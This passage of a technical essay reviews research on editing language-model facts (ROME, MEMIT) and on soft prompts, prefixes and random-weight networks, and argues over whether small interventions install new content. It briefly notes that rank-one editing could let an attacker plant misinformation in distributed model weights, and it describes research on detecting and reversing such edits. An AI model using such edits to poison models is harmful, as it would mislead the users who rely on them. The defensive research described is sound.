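Fine-tuning could also insert the fact, but it either spread the new object to other subjects or failed to carry over to new wordings. ROME mostly avoided both problems. The scoring is somewhat lenient, because an edit counts as successful whenever the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability after a ROME edit exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit, but by 62.7 points on paraphrases.

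On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, ROME reached 99.8% accuracy on the edited facts and did well on paraphrases, though two editors trained on zsRE itself did better on the paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%, but this is weak evidence that the edits did little damage, because those facts can be about anything and an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) points out that zsRE is also easier than CounterFact because its facts are true, while a CounterFact edit has to work against what the model knows.

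The edited models also wrote text that fit the new facts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics, roughly as before the edit. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, though the edit had not mentioned it. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's texts more consistent with the inserted fact than texts from capped fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

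A ROME edit works in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle does not teach it that the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

### Later methods and larger batches

MEMIT, a successor to ROME by largely the same researchers, spreads its update over several layers and writes many facts in one pass. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) puts its capacity at thousands of associations. An update that writes thousands of unrelated facts cannot have rank one, so MEMIT's capacity is little evidence about small interventions. Each extra fact adds at most one outer product to the update of each edited matrix, whereas ROME's update is a single outer product. Editing at scale also has a drawback, stated in the title of *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

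ROME and MEMIT were still standard points of comparison in 2025, for example in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), which covers applying many edits in sequence, and *COMPKE* (2025), which tests edited models on complex questions. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied ROME and a refined version of it to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B as well as the two older models. They treat rank-one editing as a security problem because an attacker could use it to plant misinformation in a model and then distribute the weights. They started from successful edits, so their results show that ROME can edit these newer models but not how often it fails. The results also don't show how well ROME works on the far larger models that leading companies now deploy.

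### The argument against the latent-direction assumption

As premises and a conclusion, the argument from these edits runs as follows.

1. Before the edit, the model did not link the subject to the new object.
2. After the edit, it gives the new object across many wordings and leaves most similar subjects alone, so it now has the association.
3. The edit consists of one outer product added to one matrix, which makes it a low-capacity intervention.
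4. Nothing else about the model changed.
5. Therefore a low-capacity intervention can install an association, and the latent-direction assumption is false.

The second premise requires little for a model to count as having an association. Tests with negated and multi-step questions require more, and an edited model could fail them while still reliably producing the new answer.

The information about which city to choose has to come from the edit, even if the model already linked the Eiffel Tower faintly to Rome. A defender could use such faint links to attack the first premise, and GPT-2 XL did already prefer the false object in 22% of CounterFact cases. But ROME succeeds with practically every false object in the dataset, so if the model had a latent link from the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it would by the same standard have latent links to Glasgow and Frankfurt. Links to every city contain no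 information about which one the editor will choose.

Youssef and colleagues showed that the object inserted by an edit can be recovered from the edited matrix. They placed 600 matrices, each containing one edit, in the model in turn, and always gave it the same five meaningless tokens as input. They trained the other weights of the edited layer so that the model would name the inserted object, then tested it on edited matrices it had not seen. Without being given the subject or the relation, it named the right object for 99% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. Accuracy was still at least 87% for kinds of relation absent from the training.

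### The reply that every part was already known

The defender has a better reply, which is that only the association is new, and ROME connects two things the model already had. CounterFact takes its subjects and objects from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things, and most of them are the sort of thing that appears in pretraining data. The model already represented the Eiffel Tower, Rome, and the relation of being in a city. ROME takes the key from the model's own activations, and gradient descent finds a value that the frozen layers above can already use. In the two-dimensional example, $(0,1)$ was a new output direction for $W$, but it would be useful to an editor only if later layers already responded to it.

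The reply is convincing about the value but less so about the key, because the original network may never have projected its input onto $C^{-1}k$. Even where the reply succeeds, it defends only the claim about features and computations.

Edits about invented subjects or objects would test the reply, since no pretrained model can represent a person a researcher has just invented. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, ran such edits on GPT-2 XL. One of their datasets covers 85 television programmes, natural disasters and people. The programmes and disasters date from 2020 and 2021, after the model's training, and the people are fictitious. They used ROME to write in part of each entity's definition, then gave the model sentences to complete from about ten options. Some answers were stated in the definition, and others followed from it by common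 sense, such as that people watch a television programme.

Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 54.3%, compared with 62.9% after fine-tuning the whole model and 64.1% with the definition in the prompt. So the model does not have to know the subject already. The formula allows this because any string of tokens, including an invented name, produces a vector at the input of $W$ that can serve as a key. Some of the improvement may be shallow, since just over half of the correct answers appeared word for word in the definitions. ROME did very badly on a harder dataset of Wikipedia sentences, but the definitions there did not fit its format of subject, relation and object.

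Onoe and colleagues also varied which parts were invented. They told the model that a business executive ran a certain company, then had it complete a sentence about what the executive was famous for.

| Executive | Company | What the edited model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs | State Powers (invented) | Known for the electric car and for ideas about energy |
| Lawrence Palmer (invented) | Apple | Famous for designing Apple's Macintosh computers |
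| Lawrence Palmer (invented) | State Powers (invented) | Famous for a role in a television series, "The Palmer Family" |

The edit carried over when either the person or the company was real, and failed when both were invented. This fits the reply fairly well, because the value can point to everything the model associates with a known object like Apple, but an invented object has no such associations. However, each row is a single generated text, and the first is not a clear success. It never mentions the company, and the word "Powers" alone might explain the mentions of energy.

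*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for REMEDI, which changes the model's hidden representation of an entity but not its weights. The model had no information about the entities' occupations and predicted them with close to chance accuracy. After REMEDI inserted an occupation, the model generated fluent text consistent with it. The edit therefore added new associations between entities and ordinary occupations.

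If the claim is about associations, the edit linking Lawrence Palmer to Apple is in one way a better counterexample than the one linking the Eiffel Tower to Rome. A defender of the claim can suspect that the model already had a faint link between two famous places in Europe, but it had no opportunity to learn one between Apple and a man who does not exist. The same edit favours the defender if the claim is about features, because it relied on what the model already knew about Apple.

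### Edits that work where the fact is not stored

Meng and colleagues also concluded from ROME that the middle feed-forward layers store facts. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the strongest effects. If they are right, a successful edit replaces a stored fact, and its success is a sign that the fact was stored there.

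Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could recall correctly and edited each one at nine layers. Tracing often pointed to layers outside the range usually edited. If an edit's success depended on where the fact was stored, a fact should be easiest to edit where tracing locates it. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

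The correlation is low partly because edits succeeded almost everywhere. On a scale where 100% means that the new object's probability has risen as far as it can, ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. With so little variation within a layer, nothing could correlate strongly with success. But the high success rate also undermines the inference, because if an edit works in a layer whether or not the fact is there, its success cannot show that the fact was there.

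The result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and with related tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, that some of them happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found that the choice of where to edit was similarly flexible in Mamba, which is not a transformer and has no separate feed-forward part. ROME worked in any of three different matrices, over a range of early and middle layers.

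### Dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues propose an explanation for how an edit can work in a matrix that plays no part in recalling the fact. They begin with activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. Even if copying along a single direction changes the answer, the model may not store the answer in that direction.

Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates, and the matrix that follows reads only the second. On prompt A the activation is $(1,0)$, and on prompt B it is $(-1,0)$. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output; Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. The second could affect the output but is zero on both prompts, which makes it dormant. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal, $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have dot products of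 $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ with $d$, so the patched activation is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} + \sqrt{2}\,d = \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes. The prompts differ along a direction that doesn't affect the output, and the patch has used that difference to activate a direction that was inactive on both prompts. Copying the entire activation from A would not have changed the output.

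The output of a feed-forward matrix that maps 14,336 dimensions to 4,096 can depend on at most 4,096 dimensions of its input, so at least 10,240 are disconnected from its output. In a small GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to change which of two names the model would use to complete a sentence. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and replacing the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, though a random layer cannot have learned anything about names.

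They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching activations along one direction from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" could change the answer from Paris to Rome, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect. They also showed that every such patch has a rank-one edit with an identical effect at the patched token, and that in many middle layers ROME is approximately equivalent to an intervention of this kind.

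The earlier matrix $W$, with a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, illustrates the point for edits. It ignores the second coordinate of its input. Give the subject the key $(0,1)$, for which $W$ outputs nothing, and let the value again be $(0,3)$. With $C$ as the identity, the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The edit works perfectly even though $W$ previously contributed nothing about this subject. The edit needs only an input coordinate that identifies the subject and an output direction that later layers respond to.

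This finding supports the claim that edits install associations, because the connection can be entirely new to the matrix. It also supports the reply that edits rely on parts the model already has, because a dormant direction is useful only if the rest of the model already responds to it. A working edit is therefore not evidence that the model had stored anything at the edited location.

### What happens to the old fact

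An edit that overrides a fact should leave the original fact recoverable, and Youssef and colleagues found that it often does. They reasoned that an edit must be strong to override a fact, so it should appear among the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest rank-one component of the edited matrix was nearly parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several of the strongest components.

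They then deleted up to 15 of these pieces from each edited matrix, without using any information about the edit. At the best setting for each model, the original answer returned for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. The inserted answer usually disappeared, though in Qwen2.5 it survived in about a quarter of cases. Where the original answer returned, the edit cannot have erased what the model needed to produce it. The edit had added a new association that was stronger than the old one.

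## Soft prompts and adversarial suffixes that force chosen text

A ROME edit changes a model's answer about one subject. A soft prompt consisting of a single trained vector can make a model write more than a thousand tokens of a chosen text, or hundreds of tokens of random words. Theorists have proved that prompts can make a transformer compute almost any function, but also that no prompt can make certain transformers fit two simple examples. These results are compatible because the proofs rest on different assumptions about the weights.

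### Training vectors to reproduce a text

Suppose the target text consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$. The trainer places vectors $m_1, \dots, m_K$ in front of it, runs the frozen model on the whole sequence, and computes the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid m_1, \dots, m_K, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model gives every token of the text a high probability. Gradients flow back through all the layers, but the optimiser changes only the vectors. At each position the model receives the correct earlier tokens rather than its own predictions, a method called teacher forcing. If the correct token is the most probable one at every position, greedy decoding also reproduces the text from the vectors alone, because each generated token adds the correct context for the next.

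The same objective can train a steering vector. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), researchers froze GPT-2 and trained a separate vector for each sentence. They added the vector at various points inside the model and optimised it to maximise the probability of that sentence. The title implies that the vectors were already in the model, but the training loss used the target sentence, so one could equally say that the researchers wrote the sentence into the vector.

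### More than a thousand tokens from one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how long a text a frozen model can reproduce from one trained vector. They used passages from old books, which the models had probably seen in pretraining; fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, which the models could not have seen; and lists of words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. A text counted as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly under teacher forcing.

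| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random list (tokens) | Token gain, books / random | Information gain in bits, books / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 71 / 61 | 396 / 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 72 | 81 / 77 | 431 / 630 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 158 / 144 | 793 / 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 426 / 295 | 2,120 / 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 720 / 457 | 3,292 / 3,383 |
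| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 1,094 / 623 | 4,866 / 4,541 |

A model can predict part of a book passage without the vector, so the length of the passage overstates what the vector contributes. Token gain corrects for this by taking the number of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector and subtracting the number it predicts correctly without it. If the model gets 30 of 100 tokens right without the vector and 99 with it, the token gain is 69.

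Information gain also counts changes in confidence. It is the text's total cross-entropy without the vector minus its cross-entropy with the vector:

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM}+m}.$$

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/1,024 without the vector and 1/2 with it, the vector saves nine bits at that position.

In the Llama models, the information gain hardly depended on the kind of text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced book passages about twice as long as the random lists, but the vector supplied a similar amount of information in both cases, and the model could predict the rest of each book passage on its own. For each model, Kuratov and colleagues found a cross-entropy threshold below which the model could reproduce texts in full. For texts above the threshold, the vector reduced the cross-entropy by a roughly constant amount. Familiarity with the text did not help the Pythia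 models, which did about as well on the fan fiction as on the books in their training data.

The figure of 792 random tokens is probably closer to a best case than a typical one, since the average token gain on random lists was 623. The 99% criterion is also slightly lenient, because it allows 15 errors in 1,568 tokens, and a model writing without teacher forcing would have to continue from its own first error. But capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

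*Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) reports the same effect. With one trained vector per passage, Llama 3.1 8B exactly reproduced all 60 passages tested, which came from a recent blog post and a Spanish-language university website. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced only one of 20 blog passages averaging 213 tokens, although Kuratov and colleagues got the same model to reproduce 512 tokens. The difference seems to come from the training. Sastre and Rosá stopped after 3,000 steps, and runs on the smaller model averaged 2,988, so nearly all of them hit the limit. Failing to find a vector is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

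### What the random word lists refute

There are $10^{50}$ ways to draw ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000. A training set could contain only a negligible fraction of these lists, and an even smaller fraction of lists with hundreds of words, so the model cannot have stored the list that Kuratov and colleagues drew. Only the vector changed from list to list while the weights stayed the same, so the information about which words to write, and in what order, must have come from the vector.

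This refutes the broadest form of the latent-direction assumption, because a tiny change made the model produce content it did not already hold. Similarly, if an ordinary prompt contains a word list and asks the model to repeat it, the model's output doesn't show that it knew the list beforehand. But that prompt is at least as long as the list, while the trained vector takes the place of a single token.

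These results do not refute the narrower claim about features, because the model already had representations of the individual words and its frozen layers turned the vector into text. The amount of text those layers could recover also depended on the model. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both take input vectors with 2,048 entries, but Llama reproduced random lists more than twice as long.

These experiments are weaker evidence about associations than ROME is. A vector can make a model write that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but this is one fixed string, and it appears only when the vector is in the input. Meng and colleagues tested their edits on reworded prompts and similar subjects, but these experiments include no such tests. They are even weaker evidence about dispositions, because they show only what the model does after one input.

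Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for each of a set of 64-token passages, starting from different random values. Vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages, and points on the line between two working vectors produced errors. If the model already had a direction that represented the passage, one would expect repeated training runs to produce more similar vectors.

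### Two vectors and a single pass

Under teacher forcing, earlier tokens of the text could help the model predict later ones. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) prevented this in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*. Their input is one trained vector $e$ followed by $N-1$ copies of a second trained vector $m$. The model predicts all $N$ tokens in a single forward pass, so none of the text enters the input.

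Llama-3.1-8B still produced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words, while Llama-3.2-1B produced up to 362 and 256. The method needed two different vectors. When every position held the same vector, accuracy fell to 45% even on texts of two tokens. However, 256 texts could share one $m$ with almost no loss if the researchers tried enough random starting points, so only $e$ had to be specific to each text.

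Mezentsev and Oseledets take the lower figures for random words as a sign that the vectors don't store tokens directly, but encode something more abstract that relies on the model's knowledge of language. But the random lists, though shorter, contained more information, as measured by the model's cross-entropy. The model's knowledge of language evidently helps, but the vectors can also specify a great deal that the model would not predict from that knowledge.

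### Prefixes that hold a document

Reproducing a document is different from using what it says. Sastre and Rosá could use their stored passages only for reconstruction, and they suspect that a model would need fine-tuning to answer questions from them. This is not very surprising, since the vectors were never trained on questions.

Other researchers train soft prompts for practical tasks from the start, often with vectors in more places. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced trained vectors that precede the text at every layer as well as at the input. In its experiments, this worked clearly better than training vectors only at the input. Performance improved with prefix length up to about 200 positions for summarising text and 10 for describing tables.

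*Cartridges* (2025) applies trained prefixes to long documents. One of its templates for generating questions covers facts that only the document can supply, such as a date or a name. Another produces questions that combine the document with outside knowledge. For example, if a document names the companies that a firm acquired this year, the question might be when those companies were founded. To answer it, a model has to connect the prefix's contents to facts in its weights, much as GPT-2 XL connected an invented executive to Apple's computers after a ROME edit.

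Compression methods provide related evidence. According to Kuratov and colleagues, KV-Distill can shrink the stored attention state of a text by up to 100 times with negligible loss in question answering. But it relies on fine-tuning the model to use the compressed state better, so the prefix alone doesn't account for the result.

### Which texts a string of tokens can reach

An adversarial suffix consists of real tokens, so its limits are easier to quantify. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studies these limits using control theory, which concerns the states an input can drive a system into. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that the 2023 paper examines whether prompts of at most $k$ tokens can push a model's output distribution closer to a target.

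If a model always picks the most probable next token, each input leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are about $V^{20}$ suffixes of up to 20 tokens and $V^{21}$ texts of 21 tokens. For a given query, the suffixes can therefore produce at most about one in $V$ of those texts, which is almost none of them when $V$ is 128,000. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this limit for models that sample their output, and their result holds for every transformer.

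This count does not limit a trained vector, because its entries can vary continuously. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompted LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 single tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a vector in the same position, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences and had not exhausted the possibilities.

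Yu and colleagues also prove limits that depend on length. When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token approaches zero. When the prompt is much longer than the query and the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and the same last token. Both results are asymptotic and do not give the length at which a real model would reach these limits.

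Deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length produces a given answer is NP-complete, even for a single query, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. This theorem concerns the hardest cases, and researchers still find effective prompts in practice. But a failed search does not show that no prompt can produce the text.

Another of their theorems concerns prompts chosen to work on a set of $N$ examples. With probability $1-\delta$, the success rate on new examples differs from the rate on the original ones by at most

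$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(V+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

for every prompt of up to $L$ tokens. If $L$ is large compared with $N$, a prompt can succeed by memorising the examples. The guarantee is loose. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, keeping the difference below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 200,000 examples.

### Why a prefix cannot redirect attention

Petrov and colleagues give the best theoretical argument that prompts only bring out existing skills. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and let $t_i$ be the resulting output of an attention head. Now add one prefix vector $s$, which receives a share $a_i$ of the attention. The shares must still add up to 1, so the others shrink in proportion:

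$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = (1-a_i)\,t_i + a_i W_V s,$$

where $W_V$ is the head's value matrix. Suppose a position gave 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three words. A prefix that takes half of it leaves 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no choice of $s$ can change that.

The prefix always adds a multiple of the fixed vector $W_V s$, much as a rank-one update always adds a multiple of $u$. The text affects only the size of the multiple. A longer prefix could add several vectors in proportions that vary with the text. But when Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, the attention on the prefix was divided among its positions in nearly the same way for every input.

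Petrov and colleagues tested prefix-tuning on a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. After full fine-tuning, the model sorted them in descending order, because it had learned to attend to the larger numbers first. With prefix-tuning instead, it kept attending to the zeros and produced an unsorted list. They add that the small number of parameters does not fully explain this failure, since fine-tuning the same number of weights can be enough to learn a new task.

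The equations hold for one layer with its inputs held fixed. From the second layer on, the prefix has already altered the hidden states of the text, so the attention pattern can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns in language models significantly, and more so when they were longer, but still performed badly. An inability to change attention is therefore not a sufficient explanation of why prefix-tuning fails. Petrov and colleagues wrote in a 2023 workshop abstract that prompting methods "cannot learn" tasks that require new attention patterns, but by 2024 they had softened this to "may not be able to".

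Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove a sharper limit in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, for a transformer with a single layer. They construct two examples that end in the same token but require different outputs there. Since that token attends to the same prompt in both examples, the prompt pushes its output in the same direction both times. If one example needs a push to the left and the other a push to the right, no prompt can satisfy both, whatever its length. (A prompt also shrinks the original output, so the proof chooses examples for which shrinking doesn't help either.)

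In experiments on such examples, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length. A rank-two LoRA update to the feed-forward part fitted the same examples almost perfectly. A small change to the weights can store something that no number of prompt vectors can, so the number of free parameters does not determine what an intervention can install.

Extending this construction to several layers remains an open problem. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove that if no layer can amplify differences in its input by much, different inputs always lead to different outputs, so no prompt can fit data that pair two inputs with the same output. But this condition limits how large the prompt vectors can be. When they trained a prompt on LLaMA 7B, its norm kept growing until the loss levelled off.

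### Where universality proofs put the function

The same work contains a theorem that seems to contradict these limits. For any desired accuracy, there is a single transformer that can approximate any sufficiently smooth function from sequences to sequences when given a suitable prompt. In the proof, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues divide the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite list of functions. They then build a transformer that can compute every function on the list, and use the prompt to select one. The construction works only because the weights already encode all of these functions, so it is a clear example of the selection that the latent-direction assumption describes.

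Petrov and colleagues also have a universality theorem, but in theirs the vector stores the output and the weights contain only a procedure for reading it. They construct a transformer in which a single vector can produce any sequence of $N$ tokens. Each entry encodes one token, and the network reads them out in order. In another construction, the vector is a lookup table that stores the response to every possible one-token query. Petrov and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the limits they identify because a model's designers could choose such weights, but an arbitrary pretrained model need not have them.

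Most later universality results also depend on special weights. These results include Petrov, Torr and Bibi's *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a single attention head is enough for a prefix to approximate any continuous function, while sequences require depth proportional to their length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) obtains short prompts from an eight-layer transformer with an unusual activation function. None of these theorems implies that training would produce suitable weights.

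Hsu and Lai (2026) remove the assumption in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. Their network has one attention layer with random weights and no training at all, and they show how to construct a soft prompt that makes it approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions. The method builds on an old statistical estimator. Given sample points $x_i$ where the function takes the values $y_i$, it predicts the value at $x$ as a weighted average in which nearby points count for more:

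$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}.$$

The width $h$ determines how quickly a point's influence falls with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights. Expanding the square gives

$$-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2} = \frac{x\cdot x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2} - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2h^2}.$$

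The last term is the same for every sample point, so it cancels out of the fraction. The rest is linear in $x$, and so is the attention score between the query and a prompt vector. Hsu and Lai therefore find each prompt vector by solving linear equations that make its score match the exponent for $x_i$ and its contribution to the output equal $y_i$. With random weights and a wide enough hidden state, a solution exists with probability 1.

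This network had learned nothing, so the prompt cannot have elicited anything learned. Everything specific to the function is in the prompt, and the network contributes only the weighted averaging. The result confirms the warning that optimising a prompt can succeed even on an untrained network. But the prompt needs one vector per sample point, and a closer approximation needs more points, so the prompt does not stay small. The function also returns a single number, which is much simpler than language.

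A practical test on an untrained language model had a much weaker result. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes to extract linguistic properties from GPT-2. When the model had random weights, the prefixes did barely better than always choosing the most common class. Hsu and Lai's proof that good prompts exist for their small network does not guarantee that gradient descent will find one for a deep network and a linguistic task.

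### Learned tokens for new skills

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a Bayesian account of how prompts affect trained models. In this account, a network trained on many tasks behaves like a predictor that assigns a probability to each task and updates these probabilities as it reads. A prompt is evidence about which task to perform. It can shift probability among tasks that already had some, but adding a task that had none requires changing the weights.

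This nearly derives the latent-direction assumption for prompts, provided the network treats the prompt as evidence. But the network may not have learned to interpret a trained vector that corresponds to no real token, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian theory leaves out a mechanistic side of prompting.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) are more optimistic about new skills. In *Skill Neologisms*, they freeze a model and add trained tokens to its vocabulary, each standing for one skill. Their controlled tests use operations on strings of digits, such as adding one to every digit or sorting the digits in ascending order. Applying those two in turn to 4165 gives 2567. They train each token on problems that combine its operation with others the model has mastered, so that the token has to represent the operation rather than one particular task. They report that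 the tokens also worked with operations absent from that training, and that separately trained tokens worked together.

Some ordinary words already seem to work this way. Berthon and colleagues gave several open models three worked examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy more than adding a description of the operation. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times more common than "XNOR" in recent books, so the models probably had more opportunity to connect that name with its procedure.

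The trained tokens do not show that a prompt can create a skill from nothing. Berthon and colleagues accept that a new task must not be too different from the pretraining tasks, because the weights have to contain the circuits for solving it. Training a token can teach the model which operation a new name refers to, and perhaps a new combination of steps, but the frozen layers still have to carry out every step.

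## What counts as already represented

Defenders of the latent-direction assumption can answer every counterexample so far as they answered ROME, by saying that the intervention only recombined parts the model already had. They are usually right that the model had the parts, but a model can have all the parts of something without representing the whole.

### Features, operations, associations and functions

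Suppose someone makes a table that assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, and wants a model to answer any input with the word for the input's first letter. The model could contain four things beforehand.

| What could be present | In this task | Present before any training on the table? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The hidden state indicates which letter comes first | Probably |
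| Operation | Later layers can take a letter, find its entry and output the word | Possibly |
| Association | "B" goes with "lamp" | Only by chance |
| Function | The model gives the right word for every input | No |

A feature is a property of the input that later layers can use. An operation is a computation on features, and the same lookup operation can be applied to any number of tables. An association is a single entry in one of these tables. A function is the complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and it requires features, an operation and all the entries.

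A steering vector or soft prompt leaves every weight unchanged, so the network could always have computed whatever it computes with the vector or prompt in place. One could use this fact to defend the assumption for associations and functions, not only for their parts. But this defense makes the assumption impossible to refute, because any output that a researcher can drive the model to would count as represented.

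### Networks with random weights

The argument from unchanged weights applies equally to a network that nobody has trained. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x + \beta_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a function such as $\max(0, z)$. They drew all the weights $a_i$ and $w_i$ at random, froze them, and trained only the biases $\beta_i$. A bias is a constant that the network adds to a unit's input whatever $x$ is. A steering vector $s$ does something similar to the units of the next layer: apart from the effects of normalisation, it adds the constant $w_i \cdot s$ to the input of unit $i$. It has less freedom, though, because 4,096 numbers cannot set 14,336 biases independently.

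Williams and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer can approximate any given continuous function on a bounded region through some choice of biases, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

1. By a classical theorem, some ordinary network of finite size approximates the function, and its parameters all lie within fixed bounds.
2. A sufficiently wide random layer will almost certainly contain a close copy of every unit in that network.
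3. Setting the biases of all the other units very low keeps their output at zero, so only the copies remain active.

Here the biases only select units that were there from the start. The defender's argument implies that the random network already contained the function, but it also implies that the network, if wide enough, contained every other continuous function to the same accuracy. A library of all possible books would contain next week's newspaper, but finding it would take as much information as writing it. In the random network, the biases supply that information by selecting which units to keep.

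The effect also appears in practice. Williams and colleagues used one random layer of 32,000 units for seven image-classification tasks, mostly recognising characters in different scripts, and trained a separate set of biases for each. On most of the tasks, the accuracy was close to that of a network of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained. Nobody would infer that the random layer knew the scripts beforehand. (The proof needs far wider layers than these experiments did, and 32,000 biases are a larger intervention than one steering vector.)

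Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on transformers. They froze two random layers and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding. The tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the text, adding ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether parentheses balance. The table gives median accuracy over ten random starts.

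| Task | Random layers, hidden size 1,024 | Random layers, hidden size 16 | Everything trained, hidden size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Balancing parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

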